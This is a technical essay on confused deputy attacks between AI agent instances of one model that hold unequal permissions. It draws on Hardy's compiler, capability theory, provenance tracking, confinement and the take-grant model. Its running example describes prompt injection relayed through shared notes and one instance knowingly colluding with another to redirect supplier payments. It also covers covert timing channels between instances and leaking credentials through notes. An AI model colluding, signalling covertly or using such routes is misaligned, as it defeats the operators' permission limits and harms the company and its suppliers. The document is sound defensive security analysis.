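# Confused deputy attacks among copies of one AI model with different permissions

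## The confused deputy problem and copies of one model

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its authority for a requester who has no right to the result. The term comes from computer security, where a deputy is any program that holds authority and acts on requests from others, such as a compiler or a print service. A requester who lacks permission to do something directly can get the deputy to do it by making a request in a form the deputy accepts, without breaking into the deputy or stealing its password.

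The confused deputy problem has come back with AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them read files, send messages or change records. Companies run several sessions of one model side by side with different permissions. A session with few permissions may then get one with many to act for it. Another question is whether sharing a model makes the second session easier to mislead or more willing to help.

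### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" about events roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it by name and could specify a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they marked the compiler with "home files license", a flag that let a program write to files in its own directory.

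The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then called the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check passed, and each was reasonable. The user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. No check covered whether the user was allowed to write to that file, because the operating system received the request from the compiler, and the compiler's own license was enough.

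Hardy goes through the obvious repairs, all of which are bad. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but people had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler home files license, and noticing the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

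The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its license, and no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, which helped until some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it.

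### Permission, authority and ambient authority

The user in Hardy's story destroyed the billing file without having direct access to it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains how this can happen by distinguishing permission from authority. A program's permissions are the operations the system allows it to perform directly, while its authority covers everything it can bring about, including what it can get other programs to do. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to read the file, even though he still has no permission to.

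An audit of permissions at Tymshare would have found nothing wrong. To find the vulnerability, the auditor would also have needed to know how the compiler behaved when a user gave it a file name. That behavior is much harder to establish than the permissions, and harder still when a language model takes the compiler's place.

The compiler's rights were also ambient. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program that opens a file on a Unix system gives the file's name but presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A program with only ambient authority cannot use one right for its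 own bookkeeping and another for its customer's request, because it does not select which right to use. According to the paper, Hardy's compiler used access that it was supposed to have, but for the wrong purpose.

### How two copies come to hold different permissions

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights. A surrounding program, called a harness, runs the model by feeding it text, reading its output, carrying out any tool calls in that output and feeding back the results. Each running session is an instance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats each instance of one design as a separate agent with its own context, the text that the model is working from.

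The model's weights carry no permissions. Any copy can write the text of a request to change a payment record, but the record changes only if the harness gives that copy a payment tool and attaches a credential that the payment service accepts.

Splitting permissions this way takes very little work. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming agent Claude Code, describes helper sessions that a main session can start. A short text file defines each helper. The helper runs on the main session's model and inherits its tools unless the file specifies otherwise. One line listing fewer tools, such as the tool that reads files but not the one that edits them, is therefore enough to produce two copies with unequal permissions. Claude Code also has a built-in planning helper that runs on the main session's model and cannot write or edit files.

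The helper can also have tools that the main session lacks, because an author can connect an outside service to the helper alone. The main session then has to send requests to the helper to use those tools. The restrictions in the helper's file may not hold at run time, however. If the main session runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, the helper skips them too, whatever its own file specifies. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent page for its agent Codex, describes similar behaviour. Codex reapplies the parent session's sandbox and approval choices when it starts a child, even if the child's file sets different defaults.

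An access control list records which identities may use a resource. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no such system that treated individual running processes as separate identities; the lists named user accounts. If a company runs two instances under one service account, a database that uses such a list cannot tell them apart. The weaker instance is then restricted only because its harness did not offer it the tool.

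Firms split work between an orchestrator (the session that hands out the work) and subagents mostly for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for research that would otherwise fill the main session with dozens of files, for independent jobs that can run in parallel, and for reviews by a session that has not absorbed the author's assumptions. The manual does list limits on tools among the benefits, along with saving money by sending easy work to a cheaper model. Because some work goes to a different model, an orchestrator and its subagents do not always share weights.

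The research case matters most here because the helper reads the raw material, such as a web page, and the session with editing rights sees only its copy's summary. Summarizing may filter out an attack, but it may also hide where the attack came from, since the helper can repeat a planted instruction in its own words.

In March 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) listed documentation for subagents on seven coding platforms. The pattern was still unusual outside programming. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, though agents working for different employees could still be linked unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and code.

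### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the problem down as a condition on a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools, files and databases. R is the set of permitted accesses, so that (x, y) ∈ R means x may access or influence y. When an agent takes an action that accesses a target, it is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

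In a confused deputy problem, an agent uses its own access to a target to act for a requester who has no right to that target. In one example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee has logged in properly but isn't allowed to read the personnel database. The assistant has access to the database for administrative work, and it runs the query.

Taken literally, the condition includes legitimate actions. Hardy's compiler met it on every ordinary run, when it used its own permission to write to a statistics file that the user had no right to write to. This was legitimate because the compiler was collecting the statistics for its owner. The formula needs the qualification, which Siu and colleagues give in prose, that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions but used its own instead. The graph doesn't show whose purpose an action serves.

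They also distinguish the confused deputy from indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that a model reads while working. In their scheme, an injection requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task, whereas a confused deputy acts for an authenticated requester who lacks the right to that action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as a type of confused deputy, because the untrusted content gains the use of a human user's authority. The choice of label matters little with a single agent, but both labels are useful with two agents in a row, because the first can suffer an injection and the second can then become the first agent's confused deputy.

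### Instance A and instance B

Suppose a company runs two instances of one model. Instance A reads incoming email and web pages and writes to shared notes, but has no payment tool. Instance B has the same weights, reads those notes, accepts requests from A, and can change payment records. In the notation above, (A, payments) ∉ R and (B, payments) ∈ R. An outsider wants the company to pay a supplier's invoices into the outsider's own bank account. There are three routes from A to B.

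The outsider can send A an email containing planted instructions, and A can pass them on to B. A's message might state that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance team has approved the new details, and B then makes the change. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a forged approval of this kind, using the same Gemma 4 model for the agent that read the document and the agent that reviewed the request.

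A can instead write the false bank details into the shared notes and finish its session. Days later, B reads the note while doing another job and takes it as fact, although A never sent B a message. Claude Code's memory feature shows how much influence a note can have. When an author switches it on, the harness copies up to the first 200 lines of a helper's notes file into the helper's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task.

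B can also cooperate knowingly. A asks for the change, B can tell from its context that A has no right to ask, and B makes the change anyway. This can happen without an outsider or a lie, because A may just be trying to finish a task that it can't complete without the permission it lacks.

### Deceived and colluding deputies

On the first two routes, B is a deceived deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises that case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." On the third route, B is colluding: two programs knowingly combine their permissions for an end that neither is authorised to pursue. "Knowingly" need not imply anything about a mind. B acts knowingly if its context included the information that A lacks the right, its output shows that it took this into account, and it acted anyway. The payment log looks the same whether B was deceived or colluding.

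A confused deputy is sometimes hard to distinguish from misplaced trust. *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), posted to a mailing list for capability researchers, describes a service run by Bob that tells Alice which of her files to update. If Bob is malicious, he names the wrong file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser replied that this was "not a confused deputy, but a malicious trustee", since Alice had in effect given Bob all her authority over the data. The same objection applies to A and B. If the company built B to pay whatever A lists as due, then A has had authority over payments from the start, and the mistake is more in that design than in what B did.

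Which defences can work depends on whether B is deceived or colluding. A deceived B would act correctly if it had better information, so it helps to add a provenance label showing that the bank details came from an outside email, or an instruction to confirm the approval with finance. A colluding B already has the information, and it can ignore the label and falsely report that it confirmed the approval. A defence against collusion therefore has to work whatever B does. For example, a policy check written in ordinary code outside the model can block any change of bank details until a human has confirmed it. The check must not rely on B to state truthfully who asked for the change.

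Miller and Shapiro draw the same distinction more generally. One can bound a program's authority by looking only at how permissions are arranged, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile. Or one can rely on some programs to behave in known ways and get a tighter bound, which holds as long as they do. Defences for a deceived deputy mostly rely on known behaviour, while defences against collusion have to rely on permissions alone.

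A limit that already assumes hostile programs is no weaker when two of those programs are copies, at least over the open channels that Miller and Shapiro analyse (they set hidden channels aside). Sharing a model can weaken a limit that depends on B's good behaviour, because wording that got past A has in effect already been tested on B's weights. Even different models share many mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies probably share more, though A and B work from different contexts, and B may refuse a request that A passed along without objection. Reid and colleagues also point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so B might well have believed even a sender that was not a copy.

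## What theory proves when the deputy is deceived

In Hardy's preferred repair, a user sends the compiler a capability for the file instead of a file name, which anyone could type. Users can send only the capabilities they hold.

Hardy retells the story on these terms. The staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies another for the place where it should go. The compiler writes its statistics through the staff's capability and the debugging output through the user's, and it never needs a file name. A user who wants to destroy the billing records may know that they are in (SYSX)BILL, but cannot ask the compiler to write there, because the compiler has no use for the name and the user has no capability for that file.

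If the user does hold a capability for the billing file, the compiler will overwrite the records. Spiessens (2007), in *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, argues that a similar compiler is not confused in this case, because the client had the "full right to use (and abuse) that file anyway". The mistake was giving the client that capability.

Unix already has something close to this. A process that opens a file gets a file descriptor, a number through which it can use that one file. It can pass the descriptor to another process. A launcher running under the user's account could open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. If the user named the billing file, the launcher would fail to open it. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. One difference is that an access control list governs the channel through which processes pass descriptors.

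### How a program obtains a capability

The repair works only if the user has no other way to get a capability for the billing file. In the object-capability model, programs consist of objects that affect one another only by sending messages along references. An object can obtain a reference in four ways. It may have the reference when the system starts (initial conditions). It may create another object and receive the only reference to it (parenthood). Its creator may give it some of the creator's own references when creating it (endowment). Lastly, an object with references to two others may send one of them a reference to the other (introduction).

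Suppose an orchestrator starts with references to a mailbox and a payment service. It creates a helper to read mail and gives it only the mailbox reference. The helper cannot guess or compute a reference to the payment service. It can get one only from an object that already has references to both the helper and the payment service. An engineer can therefore follow the existing references to work out which objects could ever give the helper that reference, without knowing how the helper behaves.

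Most programming languages break these rules somewhere, for example by letting any code import a module that opens files. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enforce them by making an AI agent write its actions as code in a restricted form of Scala 3. This form bans features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type casts and run-time reflection.

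### Access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent

"The Equivalence Myth" is Miller and colleagues' name for a common view that capabilities and access control lists were the same thing stored differently. The view came from the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. An access control list is one column, kept with the resource, and a list of capabilities is one row, kept with the subject.

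One objection to the access matrix is that it is a snapshot. It does not show the rules by which the cells change, so two systems with the same matrix today can allow very different ones tomorrow. It also does not show how subjects refer to resources. An access control list is stored with the file and names the subjects that may use it, so a subject needs a separate way to refer to the file, such as a filename, which carries no rights. A capability is held by the subject and can both refer to the file and grant rights to it.

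Miller and colleagues compare four models using seven properties. Besides the column and row models, they consider capabilities as keys, which holders can copy and give to anyone, and object capabilities, which they say describe nearly all real capability systems. In the property names, "authority" means the ability to access a resource, which is closer to what the later literature calls permission.

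| Property | Access control lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority: naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation: a running subject can start another one | in practice, no | in practice, yes | yes | yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management: each subject manages its own rights | in practice, no | in practice, yes | yes | yes |
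| D. No ambient authority: a subject must select the right it uses | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of authorities: resources are also subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels: X can pass a right to Y only if X has access to Y | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation: new resources can appear at any time | yes | yes | yes | yes |

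Property A is the only one that access control lists cannot have. They also lack B and C in practice, though the matrix doesn't rule out either property. Because they lack B, a database can't distinguish between two instances running under one service account. G distinguishes all four models from "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism with a fixed set of flags that grant broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file.

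*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gives a small programming language two alternative sets of rules. The access control rules check a program's rights when it writes to a storage location. The capability rules check every value the program obtains, and stop the program if the value is a write capability it is not entitled to use. The paper formally proves that every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under the access control rules, but not the reverse. For example, only the access control rules let a program store a reference to a location that it cannot write to. An attacker can then leave such a reference where a deputy will pick it up, which is how the compiler attack works in the paper's model.

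### The 2003 argument about confused deputies

Miller and colleagues trace the compiler's problem to the lack of properties D and A. Property D, which requires selecting a right for each request, helps but may not be enough. If capabilities are modeled as keys, a deputy could still go to whichever door a customer names and try every key it owns. Property A prevents this because a customer cannot name a door without handing over its key. An attacker therefore cannot direct the deputy to anything the attacker has no right to use. A also implies D, since every request comes with the right it relies on.

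This argument covers one common type of attack, and its authors add that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. Others have made the claim without that qualification. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal for AI agents from the security company Semgrep, describes object capabilities this way: "No ambient authority. No identity questions. No confused deputies."

In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked other capability researchers whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie answered that it can contain one. A deputy can store its capabilities in a map, a table indexed by name, and let the client choose one. The client then sends a name instead of a capability, as at Tymshare.

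Mark Miller, the first author of the 2003 paper, replied that its argument was precise but informal. Loosely, the argument is that a deputy is safe if it uses only object capabilities to designate, or pick out, the things it acts on. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet, though he thought most of those were safe anyway.

Miller suggested Spiessens's thesis as a place to look for formal proofs. Spiessens used a model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a system, on a client, a deputy and a file belonging to each. The deputy had to be able to use the client's file for the client's purposes, but never use its own file for them. With no assumptions about the deputy's file, the checker found a single solution, with seven restrictions on the deputy. For instance, the deputy must not return its own file to the client, or send it to the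 client's file, which might actually be a hostile program. It also must not send its own file to itself, because it might then mistake the file for one supplied by a client.

A deputy that holds capabilities can avoid confusion, but it still has to behave correctly. Spiessens describes the problem as one of the deputy's intentions and says nobody can solve it without the deputy's cooperation. In his model, the deputy also has a fixed rule that any file it received from someone else is a client's, but a language model has no such rule.

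### What counts as a confused deputy attack

Rajani and colleagues formally defined confused deputy attacks to find out whether capabilities prevent all of them. They believe theirs was the first formal definition.

In their language, a principal owns each storage location, and some principals rank above others. Code can write to a location only if it runs at the rank of the location's owner or higher. A program is a series of blocks running at various ranks, with a gap where an attacker can insert any code that runs at the attacker's own rank. The attacker wants to change certain locations.

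Take any attacker code, and let v be the value in location r when the program finishes. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every choice of attacker code and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

- No adversary control: whatever other code the attacker inserts, r still ends up containing v.
- Direct adversary write: the attacker could have put v in r by running some code alone, without the deputy.

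In a confused deputy attack, the attacker has some control over the result but needs the deputy because they cannot write the value directly.

Rajani and colleagues' definition concerns influence, whereas the condition from Siu and colleagues concerns access. The access condition flags a deputy that always writes the number 1 to a protected file, because the deputy has access to the file and the user does not. Under Rajani and colleagues' definition there is no attack, because nothing the user does changes the result.

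Some influence is legitimate, however. A customer who compiles a longer program should get a larger bill, even though customers cannot write to the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark a block as endorsed, meaning that the deputy intentionally acts on someone else's input there. Their revised definition applies only to stretches of a program without an endorsed block, and it does not cover whether an endorsement was wise.

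The definition is weaker than information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data never affect trusted data. The test for integrity runs the program twice, with any two pieces of attacker code and any two starting memories that agree on every protected location but may differ elsewhere. The program fails if the protected locations can differ at the end. Rajani and colleagues prove that a program with integrity is free of confused deputy attacks. The converse is false, because a program that copies an unprotected location into a protected one fails the integrity test even if it has no place for attacker code, and without an attacker there can be no confused deputy attack.

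### A small program that capabilities do not protect

Capabilities do stop the compiler attack under this definition. The attacker would have to give the compiler a write capability for the target, and the rules prevent the attacker from obtaining one. But consider this deputy, adapted from one of Rajani and colleagues' examples:

`if a then h := 41 else h := 42`

The attacker can write to a but not to h. The deputy can write to h using a capability that is part of its own code. Suppose h starts at 0. The attacker stores "true" in a, which the rules permit. The deputy reads a and gets a truth value, so there is no capability to check. The deputy then uses its own capability to write 41 to h, which the rules also permit.

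If the attacker had stored "false", h would have ended at 42, so the attacker controls the result. The attacker could not have changed h from 0 by running alone. Neither condition in the definition holds, so this is a confused deputy attack. The capability rules applied throughout, and the attacker never handled a capability for h.

Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, because the deputy already has the capability and the attacker only influences its use. They give two more examples. In a value attack, the deputy copies the attacker's data into a protected location, as when a web server passes a malicious command to a database. In an initial heap attack, the program starts with a powerful capability already in memory, and the deputy later uses that capability to write the attacker's data.

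The paper also proves that capabilities are sufficient under two restrictions. Neither the starting memory nor the code of any unendorsed deputy may contain a write capability for a location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. The paper calls these restrictions "extremely strong" and says they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Even Hardy's repaired compiler would violate them if an attacker wanted to alter the statistics file, unless the staff endorsed the block that writes the statistics.

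### Tracking where data came from

Rajani and colleagues instead give each value a provenance label, which records how trustworthy its sources are. A value gets a low label if data from a low-ranking principal went into it. Before an unendorsed block writes a value to a location, the system checks that the value's label is at least as high as the rank of the location's owner.

A simple version of provenance tracking labels only data that the program reads or copies. It stops the value attack and the initial heap attack but not the program above, because 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code and have high labels. Full tracking also labels the current point in the program. That label drops to the label of a when the deputy enters the "if" statement and returns to its earlier level when the deputy leaves. Both writes to h happen under the attacker's low label, so the system blocks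 them.

Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking "unconditionally" prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, points out that "unconditionally" is relative to that language. It means the theorem needs no restrictions on the code or the starting memory, though endorsed blocks remain exempt.

Full tracking also blocks harmless programs. It stops the same "if" statement even when no attacker is present, if a's owner ranks below h's. Mark Miller raised this problem in *Capabilities and prompt injection* (Karp, 2025), a discussion of CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. He thought that CaMeL's labels resembled the simpler kind of tracking, which is useful against a model's innocent mistakes. Defending against code from a malicious author would require something like full information-flow control,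 with "a vast loss of precision".

*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) puts the check in a type system and proves that well-typed programs are free of confused deputy attacks, but it defines these attacks differently. Each trusted function declares how trustworthy its callers must be, and an attack is a call that breaks this rule. A call from an untrusted caller is therefore not an attack if the declaration allows it.

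Gallo tracks rights instead of influence. Each event in a system carries a set of operations it may perform, written C. An ordinary step can keep or shrink this set but never enlarge it. Where two chains of events meet, the result keeps at most the operations that both chains carried. If a request q leads to an effect e through ordinary steps, then

C(e) ⊆ C(q),

and the effect can use only rights that the request carried, whatever else the deputy holds. The proof assumes that the system records every relevant cause and checks every protected effect. It does not cover steps that someone has explicitly authorised to combine rights.

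### Applying the results to A and B

Rajani and colleagues studied a small programming language, so applying their theorems to two instances of a language model is an inference. Suppose the company that runs both instances adopts capabilities throughout. Instance B, which can change payment records, holds an unforgeable reference to each supplier's record, while instance A, the email reader, holds none.

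A planted email leads A to write in the notes that the supplier Acme has changed banks. B reads this, selects the capability for Acme's record from those it holds, and uses it to enter the new account number. A never had a capability for the record and did not need one. This is implicit designation, because A's text influenced both which capability B used and what B wrote with it.

The assumption Mark Miller described, that a deputy uses only capabilities to designate resources, fails here. B's tool calls satisfy it because each call must include a reference, but A's message violates it because the word "Acme" identifies a payment record without carrying any right to it. B turns the word into a reference, much as Leslie's map does, but nobody has written down B's lookup rule.

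Surapani and colleagues describe the same change in general terms. In their account, an operating system's deputy receives an explicit call, whereas an agent receives the adversarial request as content in a document, email or tool response. The agent's decision is also probabilistic and depends on its prompt. In their example, an orchestrator reads a malicious email and passes the job to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that an email prompted the request. They do not specify whether the two agents run the same model, but the example applies either way.

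Miller and colleagues advised deputies to label each capability with its purpose. In B's prompt, the label could be a rule that B may change bank details only after the finance team approves. But B has to judge from text whether the team has approved, and A's note may contain a forged approval. The label helps only if B can check the approval against something A cannot write.

The capability restrictions in Odersky and colleagues' system would not stop this attack on their own. The system treats any model running the agent as untrusted and guarantees that planted text cannot make the agent exceed its capabilities. Odersky and colleagues argue that any harmful injection must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent was not given. B's payment does neither, because B already holds the capability and leaks no private data.

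*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a similar limit for leaks. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. If B may email Acme, for example, such a monitor cannot stop B from putting another supplier's details in the email. This limit applies whichever models the agents run. *DelegateGuard* also proves that narrowing capabilities as agents delegate work can contain several kinds of attack, including attempts to gain extra authority.

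Full provenance tracking would block the false bank details, but it would also block much of B's legitimate work. In Rajani and colleagues' language, the label recovers at the end of an "if" statement because the system can determine where the attacker's influence on the program's path stops. A language model has no such point, since anything in its context may affect anything it writes later. Once B had read A's notes, a strict system would have to give all of B's output a low label, and B could no longer change any payment record in that session. Gallo's rule has the same effect, because a request from A carries no right to make payments.

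To get useful work out of B, the company has to endorse some step. If it endorsed B's decisions as a whole, the theorem would not cover the payments. It would do better to endorse a much smaller step, such as a person's confirmation of new bank details, and leave everything else under the tracking rules. The company would still rely on that person to notice a false account number.

Capabilities still limit what a deceived B can do. Rajani and colleagues prove that, under either set of rules, code never changes a location it has no right to write to. If B's capability allows payments only to the account already on file, A's text may affect when B pays and how much, but an attacker would need another deputy with the right to change the account to redirect the money. This holds whether or not A and B share a model.

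## What theory proves when the two programs cooperate

If B colludes, it can ignore labels and instructions, so the company needs limits that hold whatever the two instances do. Computer scientists began to study such limits in the 1970s, starting with the case of a program that tries to pass a secret to an accomplice.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The service might send the data to the service's owner. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can pass information only to the customer.

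Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data to its owner. It could keep the data until the owner next used the service, write the data to a file, send a message, or encode some of the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. Some leaks do not require write permission. Suppose the operating system blocks one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The service can open and close a file that it may only read, while the owner's program keeps trying to write to it. Each success or failure conveys one bit. The service can also alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine can time the slowdowns.

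Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel, the files as storage channels, and changes in the machine's speed as a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

A program that keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program is confined, but it can do very little, since even reading a file requires calling the operating system. Lampson's more practical rules let a confined program call others if each of those is trusted or also confined. The customer must also be able to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system could make the service run at a set pace. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option. Lecture slides from Purdue University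 summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that systems could close the other channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones carried an "unreasonable performance penalty".

Two cooperating instances are in the same position as the service and its owner. Even if the company removes the shared notes and blocks all messages between A and B, one can signal the other if both run on one server. The sender varies its load, and the receiver times its own responses. Leaking a customer database over a slow channel could take years. But if B already has the outsider's account number, it needs only one bit from A to know when to pay. Limiting the channel's capacity therefore protects large secrets better than it prevents coordinated action.

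### The take-grant model

A might also try to get the payment permission itself. The take-grant model, which Lipton, Snyder and others developed in the 1970s, represents a system as a graph to find out whether this is possible. The points are subjects, which can act, and objects, such as files, which cannot. An arrow from x to y lists the rights that x holds over y. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph, which only subjects can apply:

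- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: x can delete any of its own rights.

A subject can share in a right if some sequence of these steps ends with the subject holding it. This definition "presumes perfect cooperation from all users", so every subject makes whatever moves help. For graphs that contain only subjects, Lipton and Snyder proved in 1977 that sharing is possible exactly when some subject already holds the right and a chain of take or grant arrows, each pointing in either direction, connects that subject to the one receiving the right.

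The direction of a take or grant right does not matter because subjects can create new objects. Suppose A has the grant right over B, which on its own lets A give rights to B but not receive any. A creates an object, keeps the take right over it and gives B the grant right over it. B then grants its payment right to the object, and A takes that right from the object.

An existing object cannot apply rules, so it does not always connect A and B. If both can only take from it, neither can put a right into it for the other to take. The theorem for general graphs adds conditions of this kind, and a program can check them in time proportional to the size of the graph.

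### A and B as a graph

In the payment example, A and B are subjects, and the shared notes and payment records are objects. A has arrows for reading and writing the notes. B has an arrow for reading the notes and another for changing the payment records. The graph has no take or grant arrows, so A can never acquire the payment right, even if B does everything it can to help.

But A does not need the right, because B can enter an account number that A leaves in the notes. A then has authority over the payment records without permission. Miller and Shapiro point to an analysis of such indirect effects by Bishop and Snyder. Here information can travel from A to the notes, then to B, then to the payment records, so an analyst who looks only at the graph has to answer "maybe" instead of "no". In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) later worked out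 how many participants such a transfer requires.

Now suppose the company adds a credential store. B can grant rights to the store, and A can take rights from it. Sharing is then possible, because B can grant its payment right to the store and A can take that right from there.

Theft is still impossible. Snyder defines theft as acquiring a right without any original owner granting it. A subject can steal a right it lacks exactly when it could acquire the take right over someone who holds that right. Nobody has the take right over B, and none of the four rules can create one, so A gets the payment right only if B grants it.

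A different arrangement does allow theft. Suppose A has the take right over an orchestrator, which has the take right over B. A can take the orchestrator's right over B, then use it to take B's payment right, without any action by the orchestrator or B. In practice, A might read an administrator's key in the orchestrator's settings and use it to copy B's credentials.

Snyder's definition of theft also includes cases where an owner helps by granting some other right, because the owner "could be duped into participating". It therefore covers the case where B is tricked into granting A a right that seems harmless but lets A obtain the payment right.

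Snyder also calculates the smallest number of conspirators, meaning subjects that must apply at least one rule. The theft through the orchestrator needs only A, and the transfer through the credential store needs both A and B. If A and B can instead each grant rights to a third instance, C, but cannot take rights from it, then C has to pass the payment right on, making three conspirators. To find the number in general, Snyder draws a second graph that links any two subjects that can pass a right between them without help from others, and counts the subjects on the shortest path.

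Conspirators can delete the rights they used, so the final graph may not show who took part. Snyder left open how to identify them afterwards.

### When no algorithm can check the permissions

The take-grant model is quick to analyze because its rules are fixed and simple. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a more general model in which designers write their own rules. Their model records rights in an access matrix. Each rule, called a command, checks that certain rights are present and then makes a series of changes, such as adding a right or creating a subject. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it.

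Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's current state. Each possible move becomes a command. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether this will happen.

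Safety can still be decided for some systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Safety is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, though the check may take impractically long. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem to mean that safety is never decidable, when researchers have proved it decidable for at least three protection systems. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the main theorem. They also proved that safety is undecidable under several other definitions.

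Permission rules for AI agents could come to resemble the general model. A company might let B lend A a credential while a support ticket is open and a manager's approval is on file, then let that loan trigger further rules. As the company writes such rules more freely, it can rely less on any program to find every way to obtain the payment right.

### Whether capability systems can confine a program

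W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability system could not keep secrets from flowing to people without clearance. In Boebert's example, Alice and a memory segment called Low are at a lower security level, and Bob and a segment called High are at a higher one. Nobody may read from a level above their own or write to a level below it. Alice has a capability for writing to Low, and she stores it in Low itself. Bob may read Low, so he picks up the capability. He can then copy secrets from High to Low.

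Later authors cited this argument as evidence that capability systems cannot solve the confinement problem. Miller and colleagues replied that the argument assumes capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems handle the two separately, so permission to read data from Low does not include permission to fetch capabilities from it. If no channel between the levels carries capabilities, Bob cannot get Alice's capabilities, although Alice can still send data up to High. More generally, no right can enter or leave a group of programs if no path of references connects the group to the rest of the system.

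Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's attack works with password capabilities, which are strings of bits that anyone who knows them can use. The access keys that many AI agents use for online services are such strings. If the key for the payment service appears in B's context, B can write it in the notes, and A can use it if A can reach the service. The notes then work as a credential store, although the company never meant to give either instance a take or grant right. To prevent this, the harness can keep the key and attach it only after B has written a tool call, so B has no key to pass on.

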